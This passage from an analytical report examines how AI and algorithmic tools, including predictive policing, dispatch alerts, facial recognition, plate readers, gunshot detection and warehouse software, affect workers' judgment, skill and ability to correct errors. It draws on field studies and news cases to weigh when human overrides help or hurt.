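A third option is to give patrol officers direct access to the centre's tools. Atlanta's officers have this access through a phone app, and PERF reports that one officer used it to find a missing 74-year-old with dementia. Chicago's officers also have an app, which shows them whom to look out for. By Garicano's reasoning, officers with an app like Atlanta's should solve more problems alone because information is easier to get. They also get practice at searching, though an officer driving to an emergency has less time to search than an analyst at a desk. PERF gives no figures on how often Atlanta's officers use the app or how well they do with it.

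### What officers have come to rely on

Stults and colleagues interviewed 27 people about the Tallahassee centre. One analyst said officers relied on the centre much more than they had at first, and that when it was unstaffed they asked "where the heck is real time?" An officer said analysts could see things happening nearby that officers on the street could not see.

This is evidence of reliance but not of deskilling. Officers could never watch a dozen cameras at once, so they can't have lost that ability. The skills at risk are those they used before the centre opened, such as questioning witnesses, remembering local faces and cars, or predicting where a suspect would run. The interviews did not test any of these skills, and only four of the 27 people interviewed were patrol officers or deputies.

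The interviews show that information about the centre reached officers unevenly. Managers thought officers understood what it offered, but one officer was still discovering new functions "every day" and had not known that analysts could use facial recognition. Another officer wanted analysts to attend more of the meetings before each shift to learn what officers planned to do, but an analyst said staff shortages made this difficult. Analysts who know less about officers' plans find it harder to judge which information will be useful.

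### How Dutch intelligence officers replaced an algorithm

More detailed evidence on police judgment comes from the Netherlands, where software helped to plan patrols a week ahead. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) includes a study of a police station in a large city, carried out with Anastasia Sergeeva and Marleen Huysman. Between October 2016 and April 2019, Waardenburg observed the station's intelligence officers for 565 hours, conducted 33 interviews, and learned the work well enough to help train new staff.

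The Crime Anticipation System divided the country into squares 125 metres wide and predicted where and when crimes such as burglary and car theft were most likely. It used logistic regression, a fairly simple form of machine learning that adds up weighted variables to produce a probability. Its 47 variables included the time since the last burglary and the average house price. Data scientists in another building developed the system, and the station's managers decided where to send patrols.

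The intelligence officers had previously been a low-status back office that looked things up for other police staff. Their new job was to explain the system's predictions to managers, but nobody had told them how it reached any particular prediction.

At first they simply passed on what the system produced. A week has 42 four-hour periods and the system covered four types of crime, so compiling one list meant choosing from a menu 168 times. They included every prediction because they were afraid of leaving out one that might come true. Managers found the lists too long and vague to use.

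The intelligence officers then tried to interpret the predictions, because what the police should do depended on the reason for each one. If an area scored highly because of past burglaries, a patrol might help, but if it scored highly because the residents were wealthy, warning them to improve their locks might be better. The officers asked the data scientists for a tool that would show the reasons, but they received a list of all the variables, with no indication of which ones had produced a given prediction. One intelligence officer said that even knowing the top three variables would be an improvement.

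Waardenburg seems to go too far in treating the system as impossible for its users to understand. It used logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables, so the developers could in principle have displayed the largest contributions to each score. That would have answered much of the question, though it would not have revealed what causes burglary. The obstacle was at least partly that the data scientists rarely met the intelligence officers and did not think the officers needed to know.

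The intelligence officers searched police records and found a likely flaw. When residents came home to find they had been burgled, the report might give the time of the burglary as anywhere between 8:00 and 18:00. The system appeared to count these burglaries as happening at 8:00, which would explain why it predicted so many in the morning. The officers suggested another calculation, but the data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven method. They also dismissed a report that the system was predicting car break-ins where cars were not allowed, so the people who noticed these apparent errors had no way to get them corrected.

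The intelligence officers had more success with the managers, who wanted short lists and names of suspects. They cut the average list from 28 time periods to five and from 56 locations to two, and added details about local housing and known offenders. Some of their choices were questionable. They deleted burglary predictions for areas with no burglaries the week before, which may have removed the ones that contained new information. Once, two of them picked unfamiliar locations because they thought patrol officers would get bored with the usual ones.

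Finally, they stopped relying on the algorithm. The local IT desk built them a spreadsheet tool that sorted past police reports and averaged the likely times of crimes, without machine learning. They made their own selection from the results and sometimes used the algorithm to confirm it. Managers gave them about 20 minutes at the start of regular meetings, where they eventually showed a single slide of advice without naming a source. The managers usually followed the advice, unaware that it had replaced the algorithm's predictions. The head of intelligence did not want them to know, and told staff that managers "just need a clear recommendation".

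The intelligence officers had become more skilled and more influential, unlike Bainbridge's operators, who lose their skill while watching a machine. Nobody tested whether the officers' selections were more accurate than the algorithm's. The station won a national award after burglaries fell by 47% in a year, and its managers largely credited the algorithm. Waardenburg notes that burglars may have been moving to other crimes. Even if better patrols did cause the fall, managers who wrongly credited the algorithm could have expanded the software and cut the staff who had stopped using it.

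### What patrol officers and managers could still question

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the managers kept formal authority over patrols, but the intelligence officers increasingly had real authority. Managers could have asked where a recommendation came from, but they showed little interest and looked at their phones while intelligence officers presented their evidence. They did not know that anyone had chosen between the algorithm and the spreadsheet, so they could not effectively question that choice.

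Patrol officers could object, but with little effect. *Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, describes a briefing in June 2018 at which a slide named a man as a suspect for causing a nuisance. Several officers said he was a much tougher criminal and that it was ridiculous to watch him for something so minor. The commander replied that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would "surely be a reasonable link". The officers dropped the matter. An intelligence officer, not the algorithm, had found the man in a police database and added him to the slide by hand.

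This resembles automation bias, except that officers were deferring to a colleague's judgment, which they mistook for a computer's. One officer had heard how many variables the system used and concluded that it "must really be a monster". Another wondered whether anyone could predict burglaries, but decided not to think about it too much because other people understood these things better. Officers who believe a recommendation comes from a system they cannot understand have less reason to mention what they know about a suspect or street.

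Neighbourhood officers also lost some authority. They used to write the weekly list of tasks for patrols in their area, but their lists came to seem messy and idiosyncratic, and managers took over the job, relying mainly on intelligence officers. One patrol officer defended the change, saying that a neighbourhood officer is subjective and has an agenda. That may be true, but the intelligence officers were also making subjective choices, and these were harder to challenge because officers could not see them.

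Patrol officers still decided what to do when they arrived, and emergency calls still took up much of their time. But managers began asking them to report at the end of a shift that they had visited the recommended locations, even if they had seen nothing. This made it harder to ignore a recommendation quietly. A station that also recorded why officers disagreed with a recommendation could have used their reasons to improve the next list of locations.

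The case covers one station closely, and other forces may work differently. At regional and national meetings, however, intelligence officers from other stations also came to stress the need to replace predictions. In Britain, Galambos, Burrell and Webb tracked the eye and mouse movements of specialist analysts using an AI tool that suggests which crimes might be connected (*How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, 2026). The analysts used its predictions selectively and often checked them against evidence about the offenders' behaviour. They also looked at the model features that the tool offered as explanations. The Dutch officers had asked for such explanations and never got them. In both countries, the people who questioned the software had access to other evidence and a job that required them to use it. Dutch patrol officers knew the streets, but the briefing gave them little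 opportunity to use that knowledge.

### Nobody measured officers' skill before and after

None of these studies measured patrol officers' skill or discretion before and after a centre opened. The American evaluations counted crimes, arrests and solved cases while the centres were running, so good support from the centres could have hidden any loss of skill. The Dutch study documented a loss of authority and growing deference, but did not test what officers could do unaided.

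Seattle could look for skill loss fairly cheaply, because its centre is staffed for only 19 hours a day. If officers who normally work with analysts are losing skill, their results during the other five hours should worsen over time relative to those of officers who rarely use the centre. The department would have to compare similar calls and allow for changes in who works at night. It would also need to look beyond arrests, since an officer may show good judgment by calming an argument or realising that the caller has identified the wrong person.

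## Wrong information sent to police officers by a central source

The Dutch patrol officers who doubted a briefing slide had time to argue, and some of them knew about the man it named. Officers answering an emergency call have less time, perhaps only a second or two, to notice a dispatcher's mistake, and they may know nothing about a person except what the dispatcher told them.

### A phone or a gun

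Taylor (2019), in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, tested 306 serving American officers in a firearms simulator. The study did not involve AI. Each officer stood in front of a screen, armed with a laser pistol, and heard a recorded dispatcher describe a possible trespass in which an unfamiliar man was walking around a house and looking in through the windows.

According to Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*, about 100 officers heard nothing more. The others, chosen at random, got an update on the way to the scene. Half of them heard that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and half that he appeared to be talking on a phone. A video then showed the man facing them with his hands in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he quickly pulled out either a handgun or a phone. If it was a phone, he pointed it at the officer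 as if to film.

| What the dispatcher said about an object | Officers who shot the man with the phone |
| --- | --- |
| He appeared to be holding a gun | 62% |
| Nothing | 28% |
| He appeared to be talking on a phone | 6% |

Only about half the officers saw the phone video, so each percentage comes from roughly 50 people and could easily be off by ten points, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

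Every officer who saw the man draw a gun fired, whatever the dispatcher had said. Taylor noticed that those expecting a phone fired much later, a delay that could get an officer killed, but this was an informal observation.

The officers did not seem to know how much the message had influenced them. Inlander's *Study* quotes Taylor saying that they usually explained their decision by how the man's hand came out of his pocket, and that none of them mentioned the dispatcher. People who don't realise that a message has affected them are unlikely to allow for the chance that it was wrong.

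The experiment shows what a false report does to a trained officer under extreme time pressure, but not whether years of relying on dispatchers make officers worse at reading a scene for themselves. The effect it found is not deskilling, because random assignment should have made the three groups about equally skilled, and 94% of the officers who expected a phone held their fire.

### Why officers shouldn't simply ignore the dispatcher

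The same reliance means that correct information reduces mistaken shootings. Suppose dispatchers always say what an unarmed man is holding and are right in a share *a* of cases. At the experiment's rates, officers would wrongly shoot 6*a* + 62(1 − *a*) per cent of the time. This is below the 28% for officers who heard nothing if *a* is above about 61%, so dispatchers who were wrong a third of the time would still prevent some mistaken shootings.

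Real dispatchers probably help less than this, because callers have little reason to mention a phone. Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac write in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* that some callers invent a weapon to make the police come faster. They estimate that dispatch had given officers information in 64% of the shootings in a Guardian newspaper database.

Johnson and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment with 51 officers and 102 students. Participants saw photographs of men holding guns or harmless objects, and had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Before half of the photographs, a message said that the man was armed, and 75% of these messages were correct. The error rates below combine officers and students.

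| | No weapon message | "Armed" message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Man was armed | 22.0% | 15.9% |
| Man was unarmed | 14.7% | 20.2% |

A false warning increased errors by about five percentage points, compared with 34 in the simulator. The effect may have been smaller because these participants knew the warnings were sometimes wrong and found out after each picture whether they had chosen correctly. But the tasks also differ in many other ways. For example, when there was no message, the man was armed only 25% of the time, so the lack of a message was also a clue.

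Correct information also removed a racial bias among students. They shot Black men at a higher rate than white men when they knew nothing in advance, but at similar rates when a message told them the man's race beforehand. Officers showed no racial bias in their decisions to shoot.

*Dispatch Information and Police Use of Force* (Johnson, 2017), the dissertation behind this research, used response times to investigate how the messages affect decisions to shoot. The analysis assumes that people start with a leaning towards shooting or not shooting, gather evidence from moment to moment, and act once they have enough. A warning could change the initial leaning or the way people interpret what they see. Johnson's results suggested that it changes interpretation, which would explain why Taylor's officers believed they were reacting only to the man's hand.

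If that is right, reminding officers to keep an open mind may not help much. Taylor recommends tactics that give officers more time before they have to decide, such as keeping their distance and staying behind cover.

Dispatchers can also leave out a caller's doubts. In November 2014, a caller reported someone pointing a gun at people from a playground swing, but said that the gun was "probably fake" and the person probably a juvenile. As Johnson recounts, the officers heard neither remark. They shot 12-year-old Tamir Rice, who had a replica pistol, within seconds of arriving. A replica is hard to recognise from a distance, so passing on the caller's doubts was probably the best way to protect Rice.

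### A facial recognition match in Fargo

Detectives usually have much more time to check what they receive. On 14 July 2025, police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, more than 1,000 miles away. She said she had never been there, but she spent more than five months in custody, Sottile reported for CNN in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*.

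Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar case, ran the photos on the suspects' fake IDs through their own AI facial recognition software. It returned Lipps as a match, and they passed the result to Fargo police as a lead.

The first check should have been a search using surveillance photos of the person who committed the fraud, since a fake ID may carry somebody else's picture. Fargo's detectives thought West Fargo had already done this. Their police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that they had "assumed wrongly". Zibolski discovered the mistake only in March 2026, about three months after Lipps's release. A week before the apology, the department still said it had used the right safeguards.

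The detectives made one check of their own, comparing the surveillance images with Lipps's driving licence, and thought the resemblance was strong enough, according to IBTimes UK's *Facial Recognition Error Wrongfully Jails Tennessee Grandmother for Six Months*. But facial recognition software searches a database for people who look like the person in the image, as ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* points out. An innocent person it selects will usually resemble the suspect, so comparing the faces again adds little evidence.

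Asking where Lipps was at the time of the fraud would have been a better check. Her lawyers say the police did not do basic investigative work before seeking a warrant. Fargo's detectives treated the match as a stronger lead than West Fargo's detectives did. West Fargo's detectives had supplied the lead, but decided that they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

Fargo has banned its detectives from using other departments' facial recognition. *Grandma Jailed for 5 Months After Facial Recognition Error*, in IBTimes UK, quotes Zibolski as saying of West Fargo's system that "we don't know how it's run". A commander will also review all matches every month. The arrest came weeks after the warrant, so a monthly review might have prevented it, but only if the commander had asked which photo the software had searched with.

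In a Florida case, police had evidence against a facial recognition match. Biometric Update reports in *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* that Robert Dillon is suing over his arrest, which followed a 93% similarity score from a system run by a sheriff's office in another county. The score measures how alike two faces are, not the probability that they belong to the same person. According to ACLU of Florida, which represents Dillon, he lived five hours away, and a search of licence plate records found no sign of his car near the scene. The court has not yet ruled on these claims.

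An officer on the spot can make the same mistake. A man in Reno, Nevada, sued over an arrest based on a facial recognition match. According to his complaint, the arresting officer accepted full responsibility under oath in January 2026, and testified that such an arrest needed corroboration and that there had been none (Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*).

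### Alerts for the wrong car

Plate readers use AI to read number plates. Their alerts can be wrong because the camera misread the plate or because the list of wanted vehicles is out of date, and these two errors need different checks.

After midnight on 27 September 2026, an officer in Gunnison, Colorado, received an alert on a work phone about a stolen vehicle. The plate in the alert differed by one character from that of a car the officer had seen, according to the Denver Focal's *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026), which draws on the police report and body camera video. The image was blurry, and the officer thought the plates matched.

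The officer asked dispatch to look up the car's plate, and dispatch found no record of a theft. The officer asked for a second search with the letter O in place of a zero, which also found none. The officer still followed the car, which was carrying a mother and two 15-year-olds, out of town and stopped it with a handgun drawn.

The dispatcher's information was right in this case, but the automatic alert was wrong. The officer had made the correct check twice but didn't act on the result. This fits well with Taylor's explanation that people cling to their first interpretation even when they get better information. Extreme time pressure doesn't explain the mistake well, since there was time for two searches and a drive. Local knowledge finally corrected the error. The officer recognised one of the teenagers from working at her school, lowered the gun and told the deputies that it was probably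 the wrong vehicle. The department apologised and stopped responding to alerts from Flock, the company that supplies the cameras.

On 6 August 2026, officers in Brookfield, Wisconsin, pointed guns at two people in a truck after an alert linked it to a homicide in nearby Milwaukee. The camera had read the plate correctly, but Milwaukee police had released the truck from evidence without removing the alert. The officers could have discovered this by calling Milwaukee, but not by comparing the plate with the alert. They let the pair go once they called, according to FOX6 News' *Flock system mix-up, Brookfield traffic stop of wrong person*.

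Milwaukee police blamed human error and said this "was not a Flock issue". Brookfield's police chief defended the stop, saying in TMJ4's *New body cam video released from Brookfield police traffic stop* that officers had not stopped the "wrong" vehicle. The chief has a point, because the alert described an armed suspect and the officers found the truck it identified. But in CBS 58's *'Constant issue'*, one of the officers calls outdated alerts a "constant issue". If officers knew alerts were often out of date, they had a good reason to follow the truck while somebody phoned Milwaukee.

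Outdated alerts are also common in Los Angeles. The police department's inspector general examined two months of plate-reader data from 2025 and found 161 alerts in which officers confirmed the plate but the car turned out not to be stolen. Police recovered 337 stolen cars in the same period. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* describes all 161 as traffic stops, but the passage it quotes from the inspector general refers to alerts, some of which may not have led to a stop.

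Department policy requires officers to try to verify an alert before stopping a car. The department said the errors generally come from delays outside its control, such as when another police force or an owner fails to clear a plate. These delays explain why the list was wrong, but they also make verification more important. The department has since let its contract with Flock expire.

Some of these errors have led to expensive lawsuits. In Atherton, California, a license plate reader misread a dirty plate in 2021, and police ordered the driver out at gunpoint. The Almanac's *Atherton officer involved in the arrest of M-A student* (2024) reports that a rule required officers to compare the plate with the alert by eye before a stop. The driver settled the case for $45,000.

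No one knows what share of false alerts officers catch. Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) reviewed 27 cases since 2018 and found that in nearly two-thirds, officers realised their error only after pointing guns at people. The institute collected the cases from news reports and court records, which don't include officers who read the plate, see the mistake and drive on. It is also suing two cities over licence-plate cameras.

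That may happen often. The institute also reports that Flock sent 1,427 alerts to police in Roseville, California, over two years, and that the cameras had misread the plate in 71% of them. Officers may have rejected most of those misread alerts, because about 1,000 armed stops of innocent drivers would probably have attracted attention. In Oak Park, Illinois, which publishes the outcomes of stops, officers in a typical reporting period released a third or more of the drivers they stopped after a Flock alert because of data problems.

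The plate cases and the arrests based on facial recognition are not good evidence of deskilling. Officers still know how to read a plate, phone another department or ask where a suspect was. They skipped these checks, thought someone else had made them, or didn't act on the result. Time pressure explains much of what happened in Taylor's simulator, but trust in the source is a better explanation for Fargo and Gunnison. A firm rule that officers cannot seek a warrant or draw a gun based on an alert alone would probably help more than extra training in how to make the checks. The rule would need an exception for immediate danger.

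### Gunshot alerts that officers cannot verify

An officer can compare a license plate with an alert, but can't check a gunshot alert the same way because the sound is over by the time the officer arrives. Staff at the company behind ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detection system, listen to the recordings before they alert the police. Chicago's inspector general examined about 50,000 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and reported in August 2021 that officers had found evidence of a gun crime in 9.1% of cases.

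The company replied that its accuracy was 97%, based on customer feedback. Both figures could be right, because people can fire a gun and leave before the police arrive, and shell casings are easy to miss in the dark. But customers can report only the errors they discover, and an officer who finds nothing usually cannot tell whether the noise was a gunshot or a firework. Chicago's police department defended the system, saying it had detected hundreds of shootings that nobody had reported.

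Answering these alerts also takes officers away from other work. The economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares used the gradual introduction of ShotSpotter across Chicago's police districts to measure its effect on other high-priority emergency calls. They found that dispatchers took about a minute longer to send officers to those calls, and that officers arrived nearly two minutes later than they would have without ShotSpotter.

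The inspector general also found that some officers cited a high number of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone there. An officer who searches a street and finds nothing cannot remove a false alert from that total, so police can still use it to help justify the next stop.

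## Warehouse and delivery algorithms and workers' local knowledge

Like police officers answering automatic alerts, warehouse workers notice errors that the software misses, such as a box too small for its contents or an hour of work logged as a break. They can often work around these errors, but the software learns from a correction only if someone records it in a form the software can use. The evidence comes from interviews with workers and managers, and from a few field experiments that measured what happened when people overrode an algorithm.

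### How the software runs a warehouse

The hub in a large warehouse is mostly software. A warehouse management system records each item's location, quantity and expiry date. Zanoni, Alberti and colleagues (2025), in *Humans in Digitalised Logistics*, found such a system at all nine companies they studied in Belgium, Poland and the United Kingdom. AI had little effect on the jobs there, though they expect its role to grow.

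Suppose a customer orders a kettle and two books. The system finds the items, puts them on a picker's list in an efficient order, and sends the first location to the picker's scanner or headset. The picker scans the item, which confirms the task and brings up the next one. In more automated warehouses, machines carry the goods to a workstation, and a screen shows the worker how many to take from each bin. At the packing station, another program may choose the box. The one at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, uses each item's category, dimensions and weight to recommend a box and a packing order, according to Singapore Management University.

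Cheon and Erickson (2025) report in *Fulfillment of the Work Games* that Amazon's system also times the work by measuring the gap between one scan and the next. They followed three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers and interviewed 16 members, each at a different U.S. site. Workers said that new pickers had to handle more than 200 items an hour, or one every 18 seconds, and that the figure rose to 420 in peak season, or about one every nine seconds. Those who fall short can face discipline or dismissal.

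| Worker | What the system usually decides | What the worker can still decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picker | Which item comes next, where to find it and how fast to work | How to handle an awkward item |
| Packer | Which box to use and what goes in first | How to fit the items in and, in practice, whether to take a larger box |
| Supervisor | Who does which task, and whose pace counts as slow | Whether to accept a worker's explanation, and when to move people to a bottleneck |

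Supervisors at one British retailer had even less discretion. If a worker underperformed for two weeks, the system automatically sent an email that the manager had to forward, and this could lead to dismissal. A union representative said managers used to be able to consider personal circumstances. Zanoni and colleagues found this arrangement at only one of the nine companies.

Companies have good reasons to centralise these decisions. The systems make fewer errors than the paper lists they replaced, and they can instruct workers in their own languages. One British worker used to walk about 20,000 steps a day and now walks 1,000 to 2,000 because machines bring the goods. Some workers may also prefer software to a supervisor. UCLA Anderson Review describes a field experiment in a Chinese warehouse where workers were more productive, and thought tasks were assigned more fairly, when an algorithm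 seemed to be assigning them.

### Deskilled jobs and deskilled people

Zanoni and colleagues interviewed 152 people inside the nine companies, including 81 warehouse workers, and 85 people at outside bodies such as unions and technology suppliers. They report "extensive evidence of the deskilling of jobs". The head of a Belgian technology supplier said operators once needed to know the products, but now "the system guides them directly". A Polish consultant said a new employee could start after an hour of training on the device and a tour, and be reasonably efficient within a week. One Polish picker got about 15 minutes of training.

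Workers can keep their skills after their jobs stop requiring them. An experienced picker may still know the products and the layout, even if the scanner makes that knowledge unnecessary. The interviews are good evidence that the jobs have changed, but they did not include a test of how well anyone worked unaided.

If anyone ends up less skilled, it is more likely to be newcomers. A picker who is always told the next location has little reason to learn where things are, and turnover is high, so many leave before they could learn much anyway. As in Garicano's model, a firm saves on training when workers can get answers easily. A company could measure the effect by giving pickers a paper list for an hour and comparing people with equal experience at more and less automated sites.

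Some of the expertise has moved outside the warehouse companies. At one highly automated British food retailer, the more than 50 engineers on site all worked for the supplier of the storage system. A Belgian warehouse manager said "it's all a black box" about the management system, which an external partner develops and maintains. The manager could ask for changes but did not know whether they were possible. But a few workers had gained skills. A British supermarket company took some young workers off the shop floor to help in the operations room because they knew the system better than some managers did.

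Workers also know things that the software leaves out. A worker in a Belgian car-parts warehouse said the system planned routes for speed without considering weight, so people lifted heavier loads. A picker who changed the picking order to make lifting easier would probably look slower in the records, even if the change prevented an injury.

Individual targets can also discourage people from helping each other. At a British retailer that paid productivity bonuses, workers did not like to ask a colleague for help with a heavy item, because the colleague would lose time. Another of the nine companies measured productivity by team, and its workers reported less stress and more willingness to help. Individual targets probably also discourage workers from correcting each other's errors, since pointing out a colleague's mistake takes time too.

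### Getting a wrong record corrected at Amazon

If an Amazon worker goes a few minutes without a scan, the system may record "time off task". The worker may have been idle, or the conveyor may have stopped, or the scanner may have logged the worker out. Some useful work, such as teaching a new colleague, involves few scans, so the teacher has to enter a code by hand to explain the gap.

Workers can get a wrong record corrected by telling a manager what happened, which one worker called "bridging" the dead time. The manager can accept the explanation and clear the record, or reject it and give a warning. The same worker said that more than two hours of recorded time off task means "instant termination".

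The outcome depends partly on whether the manager trusts the worker. In one case, the system recorded an hour of work as a break. The worker felt lucky to have a decent relationship with management, because the same error could cause problems for other people. Another worker said managers sometimes accepted an explanation and sometimes blamed the worker for a delay the worker hadn't caused.

This is a form of local error correction, because a manager on the spot can find out that a conveyor stopped. But clearing one person's record does not stop the scanner from logging out the next person. Amazon could use these explanations to find the cause. If 40 people on the same line had a gap at 2:15, the conveyor would be more likely than the workers to be the cause.

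Managers who can edit records can also introduce errors. One worker said managers hid hours in the system to make their own productivity figures look better. Cheon and Erickson relied on workers' accounts because they had no direct access to the warehouses, and people who join online communities to discuss their problems at work may be less satisfied than their colleagues. The interviews describe how corrections happen but don't measure how often managers get them right.

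### Tricks that make the data less accurate

Amazon workers also find ways to look faster. One worker who had ten copies of the same book to shelve would scan a single copy ten times and then put them all away together. This saves time, but if the worker has miscounted and there are only nine copies, the inventory will be wrong.

A picker with a widely scattered list can also log out and wait five minutes. The system gives the list to somebody else, and the picker logs back in and probably gets a better one. The picker has overridden the system but hasn't corrected the problem, because a colleague now has the same inefficient list.

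A worker with a printer on a cart printed the barcodes for items and shelves and scanned them all in one place. The worker said people who followed the computer's instructions had to keep making the same trips back and forth. If so, the workaround avoids a real inefficiency but also hides it from the people who could redesign the process.

Cheon and Erickson point out that these tricks largely serve management's interests because they keep productivity high. But scans of printed barcodes make picking look faster than it is, so a company that used them to set targets would expect too much of workers who followed the official process.

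### Managers who correct forecasts in secret

Amazon's managers hide some of their corrections too. *The Algorithm's Middlemen* draws on interviews with 26 middle managers in the company's Polish warehouses, 14 in 2018–19 and 12 between 2023 and 2025. Almost all privately doubted the software that predicts how much work is coming. One said its predictions could be wrong by 40% or 50%.

That manager's team adjusted for the errors by taking more leave or working overtime, "without any knowledge or questions from the higher managers". Others kept their own spreadsheets. The warehouses often serve customers in Germany, and one manager said everyone knew that weeks of summer rain there would bring more orders. Local managers would prepare overtime and call the employment agencies. The same manager wondered why a whole team in Seattle could not "connect the dots".

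Managers also used what they knew about individual workers. One team gave older people jobs loading containers, where they didn't have to read the small text on a scanner. A manager would overrule a poor performance report if the worker's computer had broken down. But one manager said the extra work and explaining made this approach impossible to sustain.

The managers had reasons to keep quiet. One asked two or three questions at the end of an international meeting and received a reprimand the next day for making the site look bad. Another had learned to say nothing when senior managers were silent. Unlike the subordinates in Aghion and Tirole's model, these managers shared headquarters' goal of getting parcels out on time, but speaking up could still harm them.

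Amazon can measure how wrong a forecast was by comparing it with the orders that arrive, but it needs local managers to tell it that they saw the error coming, and how. Secret adjustments also hide the cost of a bad forecast. If a team covers the shortfall with overtime and every parcel leaves on time, senior managers may think the plan worked.

These accounts do not prove that local managers forecast better than the software. The figure of 40% or 50% is one person's estimate of how large the errors can be, not an average. The researchers found interviewees through informal networks and acknowledge that frustrated managers may be over-represented. People also tend to remember the hunches that proved right. Amazon could find out who forecasts better by asking managers to write down their own forecasts at the start of each week and comparing them with the software's. If managers did better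 only when it rained in Germany, the company could add the weather to its model and otherwise keep the forecasts as they are.

### Warehouses that asked workers first

Some companies make it easier for workers to object. At a British supermarket company that Zanoni and colleagues studied, union representatives had negotiated an agreement that new technology should be "used to benefit the workforce". An operations manager took workers to look at a robotic picking arm. The workers said the arm worked but was not what they needed, and the company decided against it.

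Workers in a Belgian car-parts warehouse tested handheld scanners as a replacement for voice headsets and complained that the scanners strained their necks. A manager also found that quality and productivity fell, and that workers were looking at the device while driving. The company halted the change. At a Polish retailer that employed most of its workers permanently, a manager relied on workers to report flaws because no manager could watch each process for eight hours a day.

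These workers influenced how the warehouse would operate, which is a bigger decision than whether to follow one instruction. But only two of the six British and Polish companies involved workers in decisions about technology. Belgian law gives workers' representatives a stronger role, though they cannot veto a new system. Temporary workers had no formal say in any of the three countries, and agency workers were often afraid they would lose future shifts if they complained. At one Polish company, agencies supplied 80% of the workforce, so most of the people who could see the software's mistakes had a reason not to report them.

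### When Alibaba's packers choose a larger box

Interviews can explain why workers ignore instructions, but they are a poor way to measure how often this happens or how much is lost as a result. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that packers at Alibaba's warehouses departed from the software's instructions on 5.8% of packages. The original software was an optimisation program designed to fill each box as fully as possible.

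Sun and colleagues identify two kinds of departure from the software's instructions. In an "information deviation", the packer has information that the software lacks and finds a better solution. In a "complexity deviation", the packer cannot follow the instructions exactly or prefers not to. A plan that wastes little space may require the packer to turn the items in complicated ways, which, according to WashU's *Washington People*, can frustrate workers and lead them to choose a larger box.

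The departures slowed packing overall, even though some packers had found better solutions. The researchers used machine learning to predict when a packer was likely to switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance rather than pressing packers to follow the original ones. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) reports that the new software assigns a larger box to orders it predicts will confuse workers.

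Sun and colleagues tested the redesign by randomly assigning orders to the old or new software. Among the packages it targeted, the new software reduced the rate of switching to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and average packing time by 4.5%.

There were 57 fewer switches per 1,000 targeted packages. If these accounted for all the time saved, each switch had been adding nearly 80% of the average packing time per package. That is plausible if the packer had to take everything out and start again. But some of the time may have been saved because packers who would have managed with the smaller box found the larger one easier.

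The new software uses more cardboard. With the old software, packers did not switch to a larger box for about 70% of the targeted packages. If the new software enlarges the box for all of them, many customers will get a bigger box than they need. Miller reports that material costs may rise, but that the reduction in delays is worth more. He also reports that the new software could save Alibaba over $2.6 million a year.

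Packers overrode the new software less often because its recommendations were closer to what they would have done anyway. Managers rewarded for reducing overrides might achieve the same drop by making it harder to fetch another box, but packers would then waste time on plans that did not work.

### When overrides help a retailer

Managers in shops and head offices also override software that helps decide what to stock. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts that let its merchants override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for growth-stage products but reduced it for mature and declining ones.

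This is probably because a new part has a short sales history, so a merchant may know something the data do not yet show. For a brake pad that has sold steadily for ten years, the data probably contain most of what the merchant knows. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports a similar pattern at a large retailer, where managers could improve forecasts by selectively overriding them when historical data were limited or conditions were uncertain. Managers could also make forecasts worse when others pressured them or their incentives conflicted with the company's.

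If the car-parts retailer banned overrides, it would lose the merchants' contribution to growing products. Allowing overrides only for those products looks better on these results. The retailer would still need to check occasionally whether merchants had begun to notice things about older products that the tool missed, such as a recall about to increase demand.

Some overrides seem to reflect habit more than knowledge. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on automatic restocking, found that store managers constantly postponed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it did not. It attributes this to behavioural biases. A manager may delay one delivery because they know the storeroom is full, but that is a less convincing reason for delaying most deliveries.

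By this standard, the Polish managers' adjustments for rain are more promising than a general distrust of forecasts, because in unusual weather a person might have information that the model lacks. The managers' advantage should shrink if the model starts to include the weather.

### What happens after a packer fixes a mistake

Suppose a manufacturer starts selling a kettle in a wider carton, but nobody updates the measurements in the warehouse's catalogue. The software recommends a box 22 centimetres wide, but the carton is now 24. A packer sees that it won't fit, takes the next size up and repacks the order, which adds 40 seconds. This local correction works for the customer, who receives the kettle undamaged. It may also help others, depending on what the packer records.

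| What the packer records | What the system learns | What happens to the next order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the box | This packer was slow | The next packer has the same problem |
| The larger box | Packers tend to use a larger box for this kettle | The software may recommend the larger box |
| "Item bigger than listed" | The catalogue may be wrong | Someone can measure the carton and correct the catalogue |

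If the warehouses send out 200 of these kettles each day, the first outcome wastes more than two hours of packing time a day. The second, which resembles the approach at Alibaba, would save most of that time. But the catalogue would still be wrong, so the company might misjudge how many kettles fit on a shelf or in a van. If the manufacturer later went back to the thinner carton, packers would have little reason to look for a smaller box, and the company could keep wasting cardboard without noticing.

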